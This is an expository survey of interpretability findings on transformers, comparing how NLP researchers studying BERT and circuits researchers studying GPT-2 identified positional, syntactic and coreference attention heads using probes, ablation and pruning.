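# Findings about transformers reached separately by NLP analysis of BERT and by transformer circuits research

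## Transformers and the two communities that took them apart

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually a piece of text, by letting each position draw on information from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it soon became the standard design in most of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. BERT, GPT-2 and the large language models that followed are all transformers.

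Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside such a model but doesn't label them, so nobody knows in advance what any given part does. From 2018 on, two groups of researchers tried to find out by looking inside trained language models. One came from NLP and mostly studied BERT, while the other came from a project on image recognition and mostly studied GPT-2-style models. They used different vocabularies and published in different places, but described many of the same structures.

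### One transformer layer

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix. Each vector is a list of numbers, 512 in the original translation model and 768 in the smaller version of BERT. Attention alone does not account for word order, so the model also adds a vector that encodes each token's position. Vaswani and colleagues built their position vectors from sine waves. They guessed that this would make it easy for the model to attend a fixed number of places back, because shifting the position by a fixed distance changes the vector by a fixed linear map.

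The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part.

The attention part contains several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every token by three learned matrices, which gives that token a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update token *i*, the head takes the dot product of *i*'s query with the key of each token *j* that it can see, divides by the square root of the key's dimension *d*, and applies a function known as the softmax:

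a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The softmax turns the scaled scores into attention weights. Scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are always positive and add up to one, so a head has to attend somewhere. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*, and large scores would push the softmax into a region where training barely changes the weights.

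The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to the attention weights and multiplies the total by an output matrix:

head(i) = (Σⱼ a(i, j) vⱼ) W_O

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stressed that an attention head does two separable things. Its queries and keys determine which tokens it takes information from, and its value and output matrices determine what information it moves. A plot of attention weights shows only where the information comes from. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a token whose value vector is close to zero, it moves almost nothing from that token.

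The feed-forward part works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers (four times as long in the original transformer and in BERT), applies a simple nonlinear function *g* to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length:

FFN(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

In the original model, *g* replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula leaves out the constant terms that many models add. Each number in the long middle list is a neuron. Each neuron has a column of W_in, which determines what activates it, and a row of W_out, which is the vector it contributes when active. The feed-forward layer's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Feed-forward layers hold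 about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Neither part overwrites the vector it started from. Both add to it:

x_mid = x + the sum of all head outputs

x_new = x_mid + FFN(x_mid)

Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. After any layer, it equals the token's original vector plus everything the heads and feed-forward layers have added so far. Papers on BERT usually call the same vectors "embeddings", which can confuse people who read both literatures.

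One complication is a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The original transformer rescales the whole running vector after each addition, and BERT follows that design almost exactly. For GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues moved the rescaling to the input of each part (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019), so the running vector itself is not rescaled. The residual stream is therefore literally a sum in GPT-2, but only loosely one in BERT.

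### From vectors to words

After the last layer, the model turns the final residual vector into a prediction using an output embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each token's score is the dot product of its output vector with the final residual vector, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Vaswani and colleagues used the same matrix to look up input tokens and to score output tokens.

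A toy model might have vectors of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, with "cat" as (1, 0), "dog" as (0, 1) and "the" as (−1, 2). If the last residual vector is (2, 1), then "cat" scores 2×1 + 1×0 = 2, "dog" scores 2×0 + 1×1 = 1, and "the" scores 2×(−1) + 1×2 = 0. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model predicts "cat".

The last vector is a sum, so the same multiplication can be applied to each term separately. Suppose the current token is "the", one attention head added (1, −1), and the feed-forward layer added (2, 0).

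| Piece of the last vector | Vector | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Score for "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector of "the" | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Attention head | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Feed-forward layer | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each column adds up to the final score. The original vector alone gives the highest score to repeating "the", and the head and the feed-forward layer both lower that score and raise the score for "cat". Multiplying an internal vector by the output matrix is called a vocabulary projection, or the logit lens when it is applied to the residual stream partway up the stack. Real models do the same sums with far longer vectors, and GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens instead of three.

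Training applies the output matrix only to the last vector, so multiplying a vector from the middle of the network by that matrix may not give a meaningful result. The table also counts only direct effects. A head might add something that scores no word highly but still matters a great deal because a later layer uses it.

### BERT and GPT-2

The original transformer had two stacks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processed the sentence to be translated, and each token in it could attend to every other. The decoder produced the translation one token at a time, and each token could attend only to itself, earlier tokens of the translation, and the encoder's output. The decoder blocked attention to later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which made their weights zero. BERT kept only the encoder stack, and GPT-2 kept only the decoder stack.

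BERT is an encoder model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues trained at Google and described in *BERT* (2018). An encoder cannot usefully learn to predict the next word, because that word is already in its input, so they used a fill-in-the-blank task. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to recover them from the words on both sides. They replaced only 80% of the picked tokens with a mask symbol, because that symbol never occurs when people later use the model. They replaced another 10% with random tokens and left the remaining 10% unchanged.

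BERT also learned to judge whether one stretch of text really followed another in the source. Its input includes two special tokens for this task. [CLS] comes at the start, and its final vector is used to make the judgement. [SEP] separates the two stretches. Neither token stands for a word, but both receive a surprising amount of attention.

GPT-2, from the AI company OpenAI, is a decoder model trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. At every position it predicts the next token from the ones before it, so it needs no mask symbol. Because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to.

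Despite these differences, the two models are closely related. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as OpenAI's first GPT model so that they could compare the two, and they describe the pair as nearly identical apart from the restriction on attention. The smallest GPT-2 also matches the first GPT, with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The smaller BERT has 36,864 neurons and 12 heads in each layer, for a total of 144 heads, which is few enough for a researcher to look through one at a time. Because BERT and GPT-2 have much the same parts, though different training tasks, agreement between findings about them is much less surprising than it would be for unrelated designs.

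### Probes and ablation

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. To test whether BERT's fourth layer encodes parts of speech, a researcher runs sentences through BERT, saves the fourth-layer vector for each word and pairs it with a human label such as "noun" or "verb". The researcher then trains the probe on some of these pairs and tests it on the rest, keeping BERT's weights fixed. If the probe does well, part-of-speech information can be decoded from that layer. Early papers also use the terms "diagnostic classifier" and "auxiliary task" for the same thing.

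Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method's serious weaknesses in *Probing Classifiers*. One is that the probe itself may be doing the learning. Zhang and Bowman trained a probe that predicted grammatical tags quite accurately from an untrained network with random weights. They attributed this to the network's vectors preserving the identity of nearby words, which gives a classifier enough information to work with (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*). Hewitt and Liang later proposed training the same probe on randomised labels to check how well it does on those. But even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present, and the model might never use it.

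Ablation tests which components a model uses to make its predictions. The researcher removes or replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, and measures how the predictions change. Ferrando and colleagues list the usual replacements: zeros, the component's average output over many inputs, its output on some other input, or its output on a noisy version of the same input. Zeros and noise can put the later layers in a state they never encounter in normal operation, so the damage may partly reflect the unusual replacement. Ablation can also make an important head look dispensable, because later components sometimes compensate for a missing one.

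In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that only describe a model, such as plain probes, from methods that intervene on it, such as ablation. They reserve claims about cause and effect for methods that intervene. The two kinds of method do not divide neatly between NLP and circuits researchers. In the best paper at the first NLP workshop on interpretability, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's mistakes to adjust a language model's internal vectors, which improved the model's predictions.

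### The two communities

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) sorts interpretability papers by their lead authors' networks and background rather than by method. This sorting suits a comparison of findings because it leaves open whether people with different training used the same technique.

The NLP community consists of authors with close ties to interpretability research at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). By 2016 they were publishing focused studies of linguistic structure, at first on recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in October 2018 with 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups, according to Alishahi and colleagues. Two of its papers already examined the encoder of a translation transformer. ACL gave the subject its own conference track in 2020. By then BERT was the standard model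 to study, and *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed over 150 studies of it. Researchers usually asked what kind of linguistic information a network captures, a question that Belinkov and Glass (2018) call fundamental in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*.

The circuits community is named after the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published on the site Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. The researchers were trying to reverse-engineer an image classifier. Some of them moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021, and a paper by Elhage and colleagues that December began the new line of work. They studied tiny decoder models and tried to explain end to end how the models compute their output, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. Many who joined the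 community were worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared results on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong.

Some researchers belong to both communities. Mor Geva's background places Geva's work on feed-forward layers in NLP, but Geva also co-organised a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the circuits community's name for its field, and co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ferrando and Voita come from NLP and build on the circuits framework. The division is sharpest for work done between 2018 and 2023 and has since weakened. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that circuits researchers have adopted probing. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still links mechanistic interpretability with Anthropic and AI safety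 circles but adds that academic labs increasingly pursue it. Barez and colleagues, who include both Saphra and Geva, describe the once scattered groups as converging.

### The findings to compare

- Some attention heads attend by position, for example always to the previous token.
- Some attention heads link words that stand in a grammatical relation or refer to the same thing.
- Some attention heads work together, as in induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to what followed it.
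- Many heads put much of their attention on tokens that carry no content.
- Vectors from the middle layers already yield readable predictions.
- Feed-forward layers act like memories that raise the scores of particular words.
- Different kinds of processing happen at different depths, in a roughly regular order.
- Some single neurons have a job that a person can recognise.

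## Attention heads that follow position

An attention head follows position when it attends to tokens based on where they are, regardless of what they are. Such heads usually attend to the token just before the current one or, in an encoder, the token just after it. NLP researchers described them in translation encoders in 2018, and circuits researchers described them in small decoder models in 2021.

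### How a head can attend to a fixed offset

A head can follow position only if position affects its queries and keys. In the original transformer, BERT and GPT-2, it does so through the position vector *p* that the model adds to each token's own vector *t*. Leaving out layer normalisation and the division by √d, a first-layer score is then a sum of four terms:

qᵢ · kⱼ = tᵢ A tⱼ + tᵢ A pⱼ + pᵢ A tⱼ + pᵢ A pⱼ

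Here A is the head's query matrix multiplied by its transposed key matrix. Only the last term does not depend on the words, so if training makes it much larger than the others, the head attends by position alone.

The sine waves of the original transformer show how this can work. Take one pair of coordinates in which position *j* has the vector (sin ωj, cos ωj). If A turns pᵢ into the vector for position i − 1, the last term becomes

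pᵢ₋₁ · pⱼ = cos(ω(i − 1 − j))

which reaches its maximum at the previous token. One pair is not enough, because waves repeat. With ω = 1, the term equals 1 at the previous token and 0.54 one place to either side of it, but it climbs back to 0.96 six places further back. A second pair with ω = 0.5 gives −0.99 at that distant token, so the two pairs together rule it out. The original transformer has 256 such pairs. A head that turns pᵢ the other way attends to the next token instead. BERT and GPT-2 learn their position vectors in training, and GPT-2 uses them in a more roundabout way.

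### Positional heads in translation encoders and BERT

Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, trained models to translate English into seven languages, with training sets ranging from about 200,000 sentence pairs for Turkish to 51 million for Czech. In heat maps of the encoders' attention, they repeatedly saw four patterns: attention to the word itself, the previous word, the next word and the end of the sentence. They set no numerical threshold and looked only at high weights that were easy to interpret by eye, so the paper shows that positional heads exist but not how common they are.

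Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time, not counting the end-of-sentence symbol. That position was always one place back or one place forward. They found such heads in encoders trained to translate English into Russian, German and French, and each head's largest weight averaged more than 0.8.

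In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) averaged BERT's attention weights over 1,000 stretches of Wikipedia. Of the model's 144 heads, four (in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8) put more than half of their attention on the previous token. Five others (two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6) put more than half on the next token.

A head can meet one of these criteria and not the other. A head that always gives the previous token a weight of 0.3 and spreads the rest thinly over the other tokens would pass Voita's test and fail Clark's. A head that gives the previous token 0.95 in 60% of cases and no weight in the rest would pass Clark's test, with an average of 0.57, but fail Voita's. Counts from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

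Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, treated attention maps as pictures. If the current tokens run down the side of a map and the attended tokens run along the top, a head with a fixed offset draws a diagonal line. They sorted about 400 maps from fine-tuned BERT models, meaning copies of BERT trained further on particular tasks, into five classes:

- **Vertical:** attention mainly to [CLS] and [SEP].
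- **Diagonal:** attention to the previous or next token.
- **Vertical and diagonal:** a mixture of the two.
- **Block:** attention within one of two input sentences.
- **Heterogeneous:** everything else.

Kovaleva and colleagues then trained an image classifier on these labels. It reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.86, and they used it to label maps from seven tasks. The heterogeneous share ranged from 32% to 61% across tasks. They took that share as an upper limit on the heads that might capture linguistic structure beyond adjacency and separators. This limit may be too low, because a head with a diagonal map might also link grammatically related words that happen to be neighbours.

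In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) measured how many of BERT's syntactic heads also follow position. They called a head local if tokens within two places of the current one received, on average, more than three times the attention of a typical token, and if this result passed a significance test across 1,000 inputs. They identified syntactic heads with the same kind of test, and about 71% of those were also local.

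*How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) clustered the 384 heads of the larger BERT without hand labels and also found a diagonal group, so the diagonal class does not depend on Kovaleva's annotators. The meaning of the diagonal is less certain. In *Telling BERT's full story* (2020), the diagonal faded in maps of how much each input word contributed to a head's output, although words near the current one still tended to contribute most. By the middle of the network, the vector at the previous position already contains information from many other words, and a previous-token head moves that mixture.

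### Voita's pruning experiment

A head can have an obvious attention pattern and still be useless. Voita and colleagues first estimated each head's importance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the score of the predicted word and divides it backwards among the parts of the model that produced it. In each layer, a few heads received far more relevance than the rest, and most positional heads were among these.

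They then tested the estimate by removing heads. They multiplied the output of each head by a gate *gᵢ*, a single number that belongs to the head and stays the same for every sentence:

headᵢ → gᵢ headᵢ

A gate of zero removes the head. The natural way to encourage removal is to add a penalty equal to the number of nonzero gates, known as the L0 norm. But this count jumps from one whole number to the next, so gradient-based training can't use it. Voita and colleagues made each gate random during training instead. They took a distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1, stretched it slightly past both ends and moved the overhang back to exactly 0 or exactly 1. Each gate then has some probability of being fully shut, and training can adjust that probability smoothly. The penalty became the expected number of gates that are not shut:

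L_C = Σᵢ (1 − P(gᵢ = 0))

total loss = translation loss + λ L_C

A larger λ removes more heads. Pruning started from a fully trained model, and only the encoder and the gates were trained further. The decoder was frozen so that it couldn't compensate for the removed heads. The gates ended up almost fully open or almost fully shut, so the heads with shut gates could be deleted.

Removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered the model's BLEU score on English–Russian news data by only 0.15, from about 29.6. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. On film subtitles, where sentences are much shorter, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

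The heads with positional and syntactic roles were pruned last. When 17 heads remained in the subtitle model, they still covered every role that Voita and colleagues had identified, including attention to rare words. With fewer heads, individual heads began to combine roles, and some positional heads also started to track grammatical relations.

This is good evidence that positional heads matter for translation, and stronger evidence than a heat map. It is weaker evidence that the other 38 heads did nothing in the original model, because the encoder kept training during the pruning and could reorganise. Spare heads also seem to help a model learn. When Voita and colleagues pruned all three kinds of attention in the news model from 144 heads to 26, it scored 28.90, while a model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads scored 28.41.

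Michel, Levy and Neubig reached a compatible result in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019). As Kovaleva and colleagues summarise it, some transformer layers can be reduced to a single head without a significant loss of performance. Unlike Voita's experiment, this result does not identify the roles of the heads that remain. Disabling heads even improved some fine-tuned BERT models by up to 3.2 percentage points in Kovaleva and colleagues' experiments.

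BERT's positional heads may partly duplicate one another. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) reported that many of the heads that survived pruning had diagonal attention patterns, which seemed redundant. A model may need some access to neighbouring words without needing so many heads for it.

### Previous-token heads in decoders

Elhage and colleagues found previous-token heads in the first layer of small two-layer decoder models. These heads interested them mainly because induction heads in the next layer depend on them. NLP researchers had asked how many positional heads there were and whether the model could work without them, while circuits researchers asked how such a head works and how later parts of the model use its output.

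Circuits researchers detect previous-token heads using much the same evidence as Kovaleva and colleagues. They run many prompts through the model and average each head's attention weights along each diagonal of its attention map. If the diagonal one step back from the current token has the highest average, the head is a candidate. This loose test classifies 69 of the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2 as previous-token heads.

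A stricter measure divides the average of the second-strongest diagonal by that of the strongest. Head 11 in layer 4, counting both from zero, has the lowest ratio at 0.01, followed by one head at 0.18 and two at 0.33. So GPT-2 has one nearly pure previous-token head and many approximate ones. The difference between 69 heads in GPT-2 and four in BERT comes at least partly from the tests, since the looser test used for GPT-2 doesn't require a head to give the previous token even half of its attention.

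A decoder blocks attention to later tokens, so none of its heads can attend to the next token. The block is needed in training because the next token is what the model is learning to predict. When the model generates text, the next token doesn't exist yet. BERT has no such block, and Clark and colleagues found five next-token heads in it. These heads reflect a difference between encoders and decoders, and GPT-2 can't have counterparts to them.

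### How GPT-2 finds the previous token

GPT-2 has 1,024 learned position vectors, one for each place in its input. Averaging these vectors in groups of ten, so that ten places in a row share the same one, barely changes the model's output or the attention of its main previous-token heads. These heads must therefore get the exact order of nearby tokens from somewhere else, rather than by matching neighbouring vectors as in the sine-wave example.

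Blocking attention to later tokens gives the model finer position information. Some early heads spread their attention roughly evenly over everything up to the current token. Each position can attend to one more token than the last, so the outputs of these heads change steadily along the text and add this information to the residual stream. Preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers disrupts the pattern of head 11 in layer 4, even when the original position vectors are intact.

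The approximate heads in layers 1 to 3 then find the previous token in a surprisingly indirect way:

1. Their scores rise towards later positions, so by themselves they favour tokens far ahead.
2. The block removes everything after the current token.
3. The heads give a low score to any token that matches the current one, which removes the current token too.
4. The previous token is left with the highest score.

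The third step should cause errors when the same token occurs twice in a row, because the previous token then also matches the current one and gets a low score. These heads do perform worse on repeated tokens. Head 11 in layer 4 seems to combine the outputs of the approximate heads. Averaging the finer position information in groups of ten greatly impairs a head in layer 2 but impairs this one very little.

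### Rotary position encoding

Most recent open models no longer add position vectors. *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* (2025) contrasts GPT-2 and GPT-3, which add them, with the Llama models, which use rotary position encoding. This method rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens rather than their absolute positions. The fastest pair rotates by one radian per token, and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian in the standard setting.

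Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go!*, worked out how a head can use these rotations to attend to the previous token. Give every token the same query, and give every token a key equal to that query rotated by one step. For a pair that turns by *g* radians per token, the score is

score(i, j) = ‖q‖² cos((j − i + 1)g)

which peaks at j = i − 1, just as in the sine-wave example. For texts up to any fixed length, a large enough query pushes the weight on the previous token as close to 1 as one likes. Barbero and colleagues also proved that a single head with no position information cannot do this. In a text that consists of a start token and then the same token twice, the last two keys are identical, so neither can receive more than half of the attention. A chain of heads can get round this limit, as GPT-2's early layers suggest.

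Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, has learned something close to the construction. In its first layer, two of the 16 heads rely heavily on the fastest rotations. One attends to the previous token and the other to the current token. Barbero and colleagues could not explain the purpose of the current-token head, since it mostly repeats what the residual stream already carries, and they suggested it might be an accident of training. They found similar patterns in Llama 3.1 8B. They say previous-token heads were probably already known, and they cite Elhage and colleagues but not Raganato and Tiedemann, Voita and colleagues, or Clark and colleagues.

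Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, defined positional behaviour without relying on any particular offset. When earlier tokens swap places, a head behaves positionally if its attention scores stay with the places, and symbolically if the scores move with the tokens. They proved that a head can do both only by spreading its attention evenly over the earlier tokens. They also swapped blocks of text in a prompt that lists people's favourite colours, and found both kinds of behaviour in Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 models.

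In these models, symbolic behaviour was associated with slow rotations and positional behaviour with moderately fast ones. The fastest rotations were associated with nearly even attention, which does not quite fit the account of Gemma 7B. *Probing Rotary Position Embeddings through Frequency Entropy* also describes earlier findings on fast and slow rotations as conflicting. The disagreement is about which rotations positional heads use, not whether these heads exist.

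It may be possible to predict some of this from a model's weights, without running it. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, calculated how much rotation changes each head's combined query and key matrix, relative to the unrotated matrix. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the heads that rotation affects least tended to be induction heads, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. Bento did not test whether previous-token heads are among those it affects most. In one experiment on Mistral 7B, rescaling the rotations in only the most position-sensitive half of the heads hurt predictions less than rescaling them in all heads. But Bento reports no comparison with a random half, so the difference might come only from changing fewer heads.

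## Attention heads that follow grammar and reference

Some heads attend to a word because of its grammatical relation to the current word, or because both words refer to the same thing. Grammatically related words are often neighbours, so a head that only follows position can easily be mistaken for one that follows grammar. NLP researchers therefore compared each head with the best guess based on position alone. Circuits researchers found partly similar heads while working out how GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name.

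### Scoring a head against a parse

A dependency parse links each word in a sentence, apart from the root, to one other word, its parent, and labels the link. In "She bought the car", the parent of "car" is "bought" and the label is direct object. Clark and colleagues scored BERT's heads on parsed articles from the *Wall Street Journal*:

1. They merged tokens into words. Where BERT had split a word, they added up the attention going to its pieces and averaged the attention coming from them.
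2. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's guess.
3. They counted how often the guess was the word's parent, separately for each relation. They also scored the opposite direction, in which the parent attends to the dependent.
4. They compared the result with the best fixed offset, such as always guessing the word two places to the left.

The best fixed guess for a direct object's verb is the word two places to the left of the object. This guess works for "She bought the car" but not for "She bought the old car", and it is right 40.0% of the time overall. Head 10 in layer 8 (8-10 for short) is right 86.8% of the time.

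The gain disappears for nouns that modify other nouns, such as "stock" in "stock market". Always guessing the next word is right 70.2% of the time, and the best head, 4-10, reaches 70.4%. Because 4-10 was the best of 144 heads, each scored in two directions, a lead of 0.2 points isn't evidence that it beats the guess. Head 4-10 does more than pick out the next word, since it is also the best head for passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was sold", where it scores 82.5% against 40.5% for always guessing the word at the best fixed distance.

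For all but one of the relations that Clark and colleagues list, the dependent attends to its parent in the best head. They think this is because a word has only one parent but may have several dependents. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) takes up this observation and conjectures that a relation is harder to reconstruct when attention has to point in conflicting directions.

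### Specialists without a general parser

Voita and colleagues used a similar test for their translation encoders, calling a head syntactic if it beat the most common offset by at least 10%. They used an automatic parser instead of human labels. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) made the same comparison for the larger BERT and for RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more data, ignoring the direction of the link. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best head, then that of the best offset.

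| Relation | BERT (Clark) | Larger BERT (Htut) | English–Russian news (Voita) | English–Russian subtitles (Voita) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 58.5 / 45.5 | 60.7 / 40.4 | 52 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| Direct object | 86.8 / 40.0 | 86.4 / 40.5 | 78 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| Adjective | 75.6 / 68.3 | 84.0 / 78.7 | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Adverb | 48.8 / 40.2 | 62.6 / 57.6 | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

The direct object stands out in every column, although the models were trained on different tasks. Gains for adjectives and adverbs are small throughout. The subject score is much higher for subtitles than for news, and Voita and colleagues suspect that the mix of grammatical persons explains the difference. About 91% of subjects in the news data are in the third person, against 47% in the subtitles, so identifying the subject is more useful when translating subtitles.

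Htut and colleagues also looked for a single head that parses whole sentences. They treated each head's attention weights as the strengths of links between words and extracted the strongest set of links that forms a tree. These trees were barely better than a rule that attaches each word to its neighbour, even though only the tree method was given the correct root of each sentence. Htut and colleagues concluded that BERT has specialist heads but no general parser. Clark and colleagues likewise found that BERT's best single head across all relations correctly picks the word that each word depends on only 34.5% of the time, against 26.3% for always guessing the next word.

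Combining several heads works far better than using one. Clark and colleagues trained a small probe to predict each word's parent from the attention weights of all heads in both directions. The probe could weight heads differently for each pair of words, so a head specialised in determiners could count for more when one of the words was "the". It identified the correct parent for 77% of words. The same probe did much worse on a BERT whose weights were random apart from its word and position vectors, so some of its accuracy came from attention patterns that BERT had learned.

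A model whose individual heads score higher on grammatical relations isn't necessarily a better model. RoBERTa generally outperforms BERT on language tasks, yet its best head for direct objects scores 69.3%, against 86.4% for the larger BERT, and its best head for determiners scores 74.4%, against 96.3%. RoBERTa may spread the same information over more heads, or store it somewhere other than in attention weights.

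### A head that follows reference

Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Mary" and a later "she". Clark and colleagues measured how often each of BERT's attention heads attends most from a mention to an earlier mention of the same entity. Head 5-4 did so 65% of the time. By comparison, choosing the nearest other mention is right 27% of the time, choosing the nearest one with the same main word is right 52%, and a hand-written system that also checks number, gender and person reaches 69%.

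Head 5-4 does more than match repeated words. It scores 64% on pronouns and 58% on descriptive phrases such as "the company", where matching the main word scores 40%. Clark and colleagues suggest that the head can match synonyms.

### The same question in GPT-2

GPT-2's attention heads can't attend to later tokens, which limits the relations they can track. For example, "the" can't attend to the noun that follows it, though a verb can attend to a subject that comes before it.

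In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured the share of each head's attention in the smallest GPT-2 that connects grammatically linked words, excluding attention to the first token. The share was highest in the middle layers. The head with the highest share, 0.42, was head 11 in layer 4, which attends almost entirely to the previous token. In their texts, a word and the one before it are grammatically linked 42% of the time, so a head that attends by position, regardless of grammar, can rank first on this measure. The fixed-offset comparison solves this problem.

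Ryu and Lewis later applied Voita's criterion to the same model and found four heads that link verbs to their subjects. NLP researchers thus showed that the finding holds in a decoder as well as in encoders.

### Do attention weights explain anything?

All these scores describe where heads attend, not whether the model's output depends on that attention. In 2019, NLP researchers were already arguing about whether it does.

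Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks with one attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explained a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Neither expectation held reliably. The rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.4 for sentences from film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. In one negative review, the network attended strongly to "waste", but the prediction stayed the same when Jain and Wallace substituted weights they had constructed to focus on "was".

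One likely reason is that a recurrent network mixes information from surrounding words into each position before attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent part with one that processes each word separately, the two correlations rose to about 0.7 and 0.65. The vectors in BERT's middle layers also mix information from different words, so the worry applies there too.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the original weights aren't meaningless just because another set exists. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any one trained model would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the tasks barely needed attention. On the newsgroup posts, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score only from 0.942 to 0.934.

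They then reused the learned weights in a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital records, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently, so the original weights clearly carried useful information. But on a similar task about anaemia, those last weights did just as well as the original ones.

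Neither paper tested transformers. They also don't refute the claim that head 8-10 follows direct objects, because that claim describes the head's behaviour, not the reasons for a prediction. But they show why an attention pattern that matches grammar is not enough evidence that a model uses grammar. Voita's pruning experiment went further by removing heads, although a drop in performance after removing a head doesn't prove that the head was doing the job its attention pattern suggests.

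### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, intervened in BERT's training. They first tracked how well its best heads matched a parse. The match rose abruptly, and soon afterwards the model improved on BLiMP, which tests whether a model scores a grammatical sentence above a slightly altered, ungrammatical one.

They then added a term to the training loss:

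total loss = fill-in-the-blank loss + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two. A positive λ penalises such attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The results after 100,000 training steps, averaged over three runs, were:

| Syntactic attention | Fill-in-the-blank loss (lower is better) | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
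| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The table supports a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability to develop. Guessing would score 0.50 on BLiMP, so the model with suppressed syntactic attention kept more than two thirds of the normal model's lead over chance. The penalty also falls on attention between any syntactically linked words, many of which are neighbours, so losing local context may cause part of the damage. Rewarding syntactic attention made the model much worse at its training task without improving its grammar. Across ordinary training runs that differed only in their random starting point, models with stronger syntactic attention were not better at BLiMP.

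The small benefit of briefly suppressing syntactic heads faded with longer training, but it suggests that they are an easy early solution that competes with other useful things a model could learn.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found the same sequence in decoders, with syntactic attention appearing suddenly and BLiMP scores rising afterward. Applying the penalty to a two-layer GPT-2 lowered its BLiMP scores. It also tended to improve the fit between the model's predictions and human reading times, the study's main subject.

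### The indirect object identification circuit

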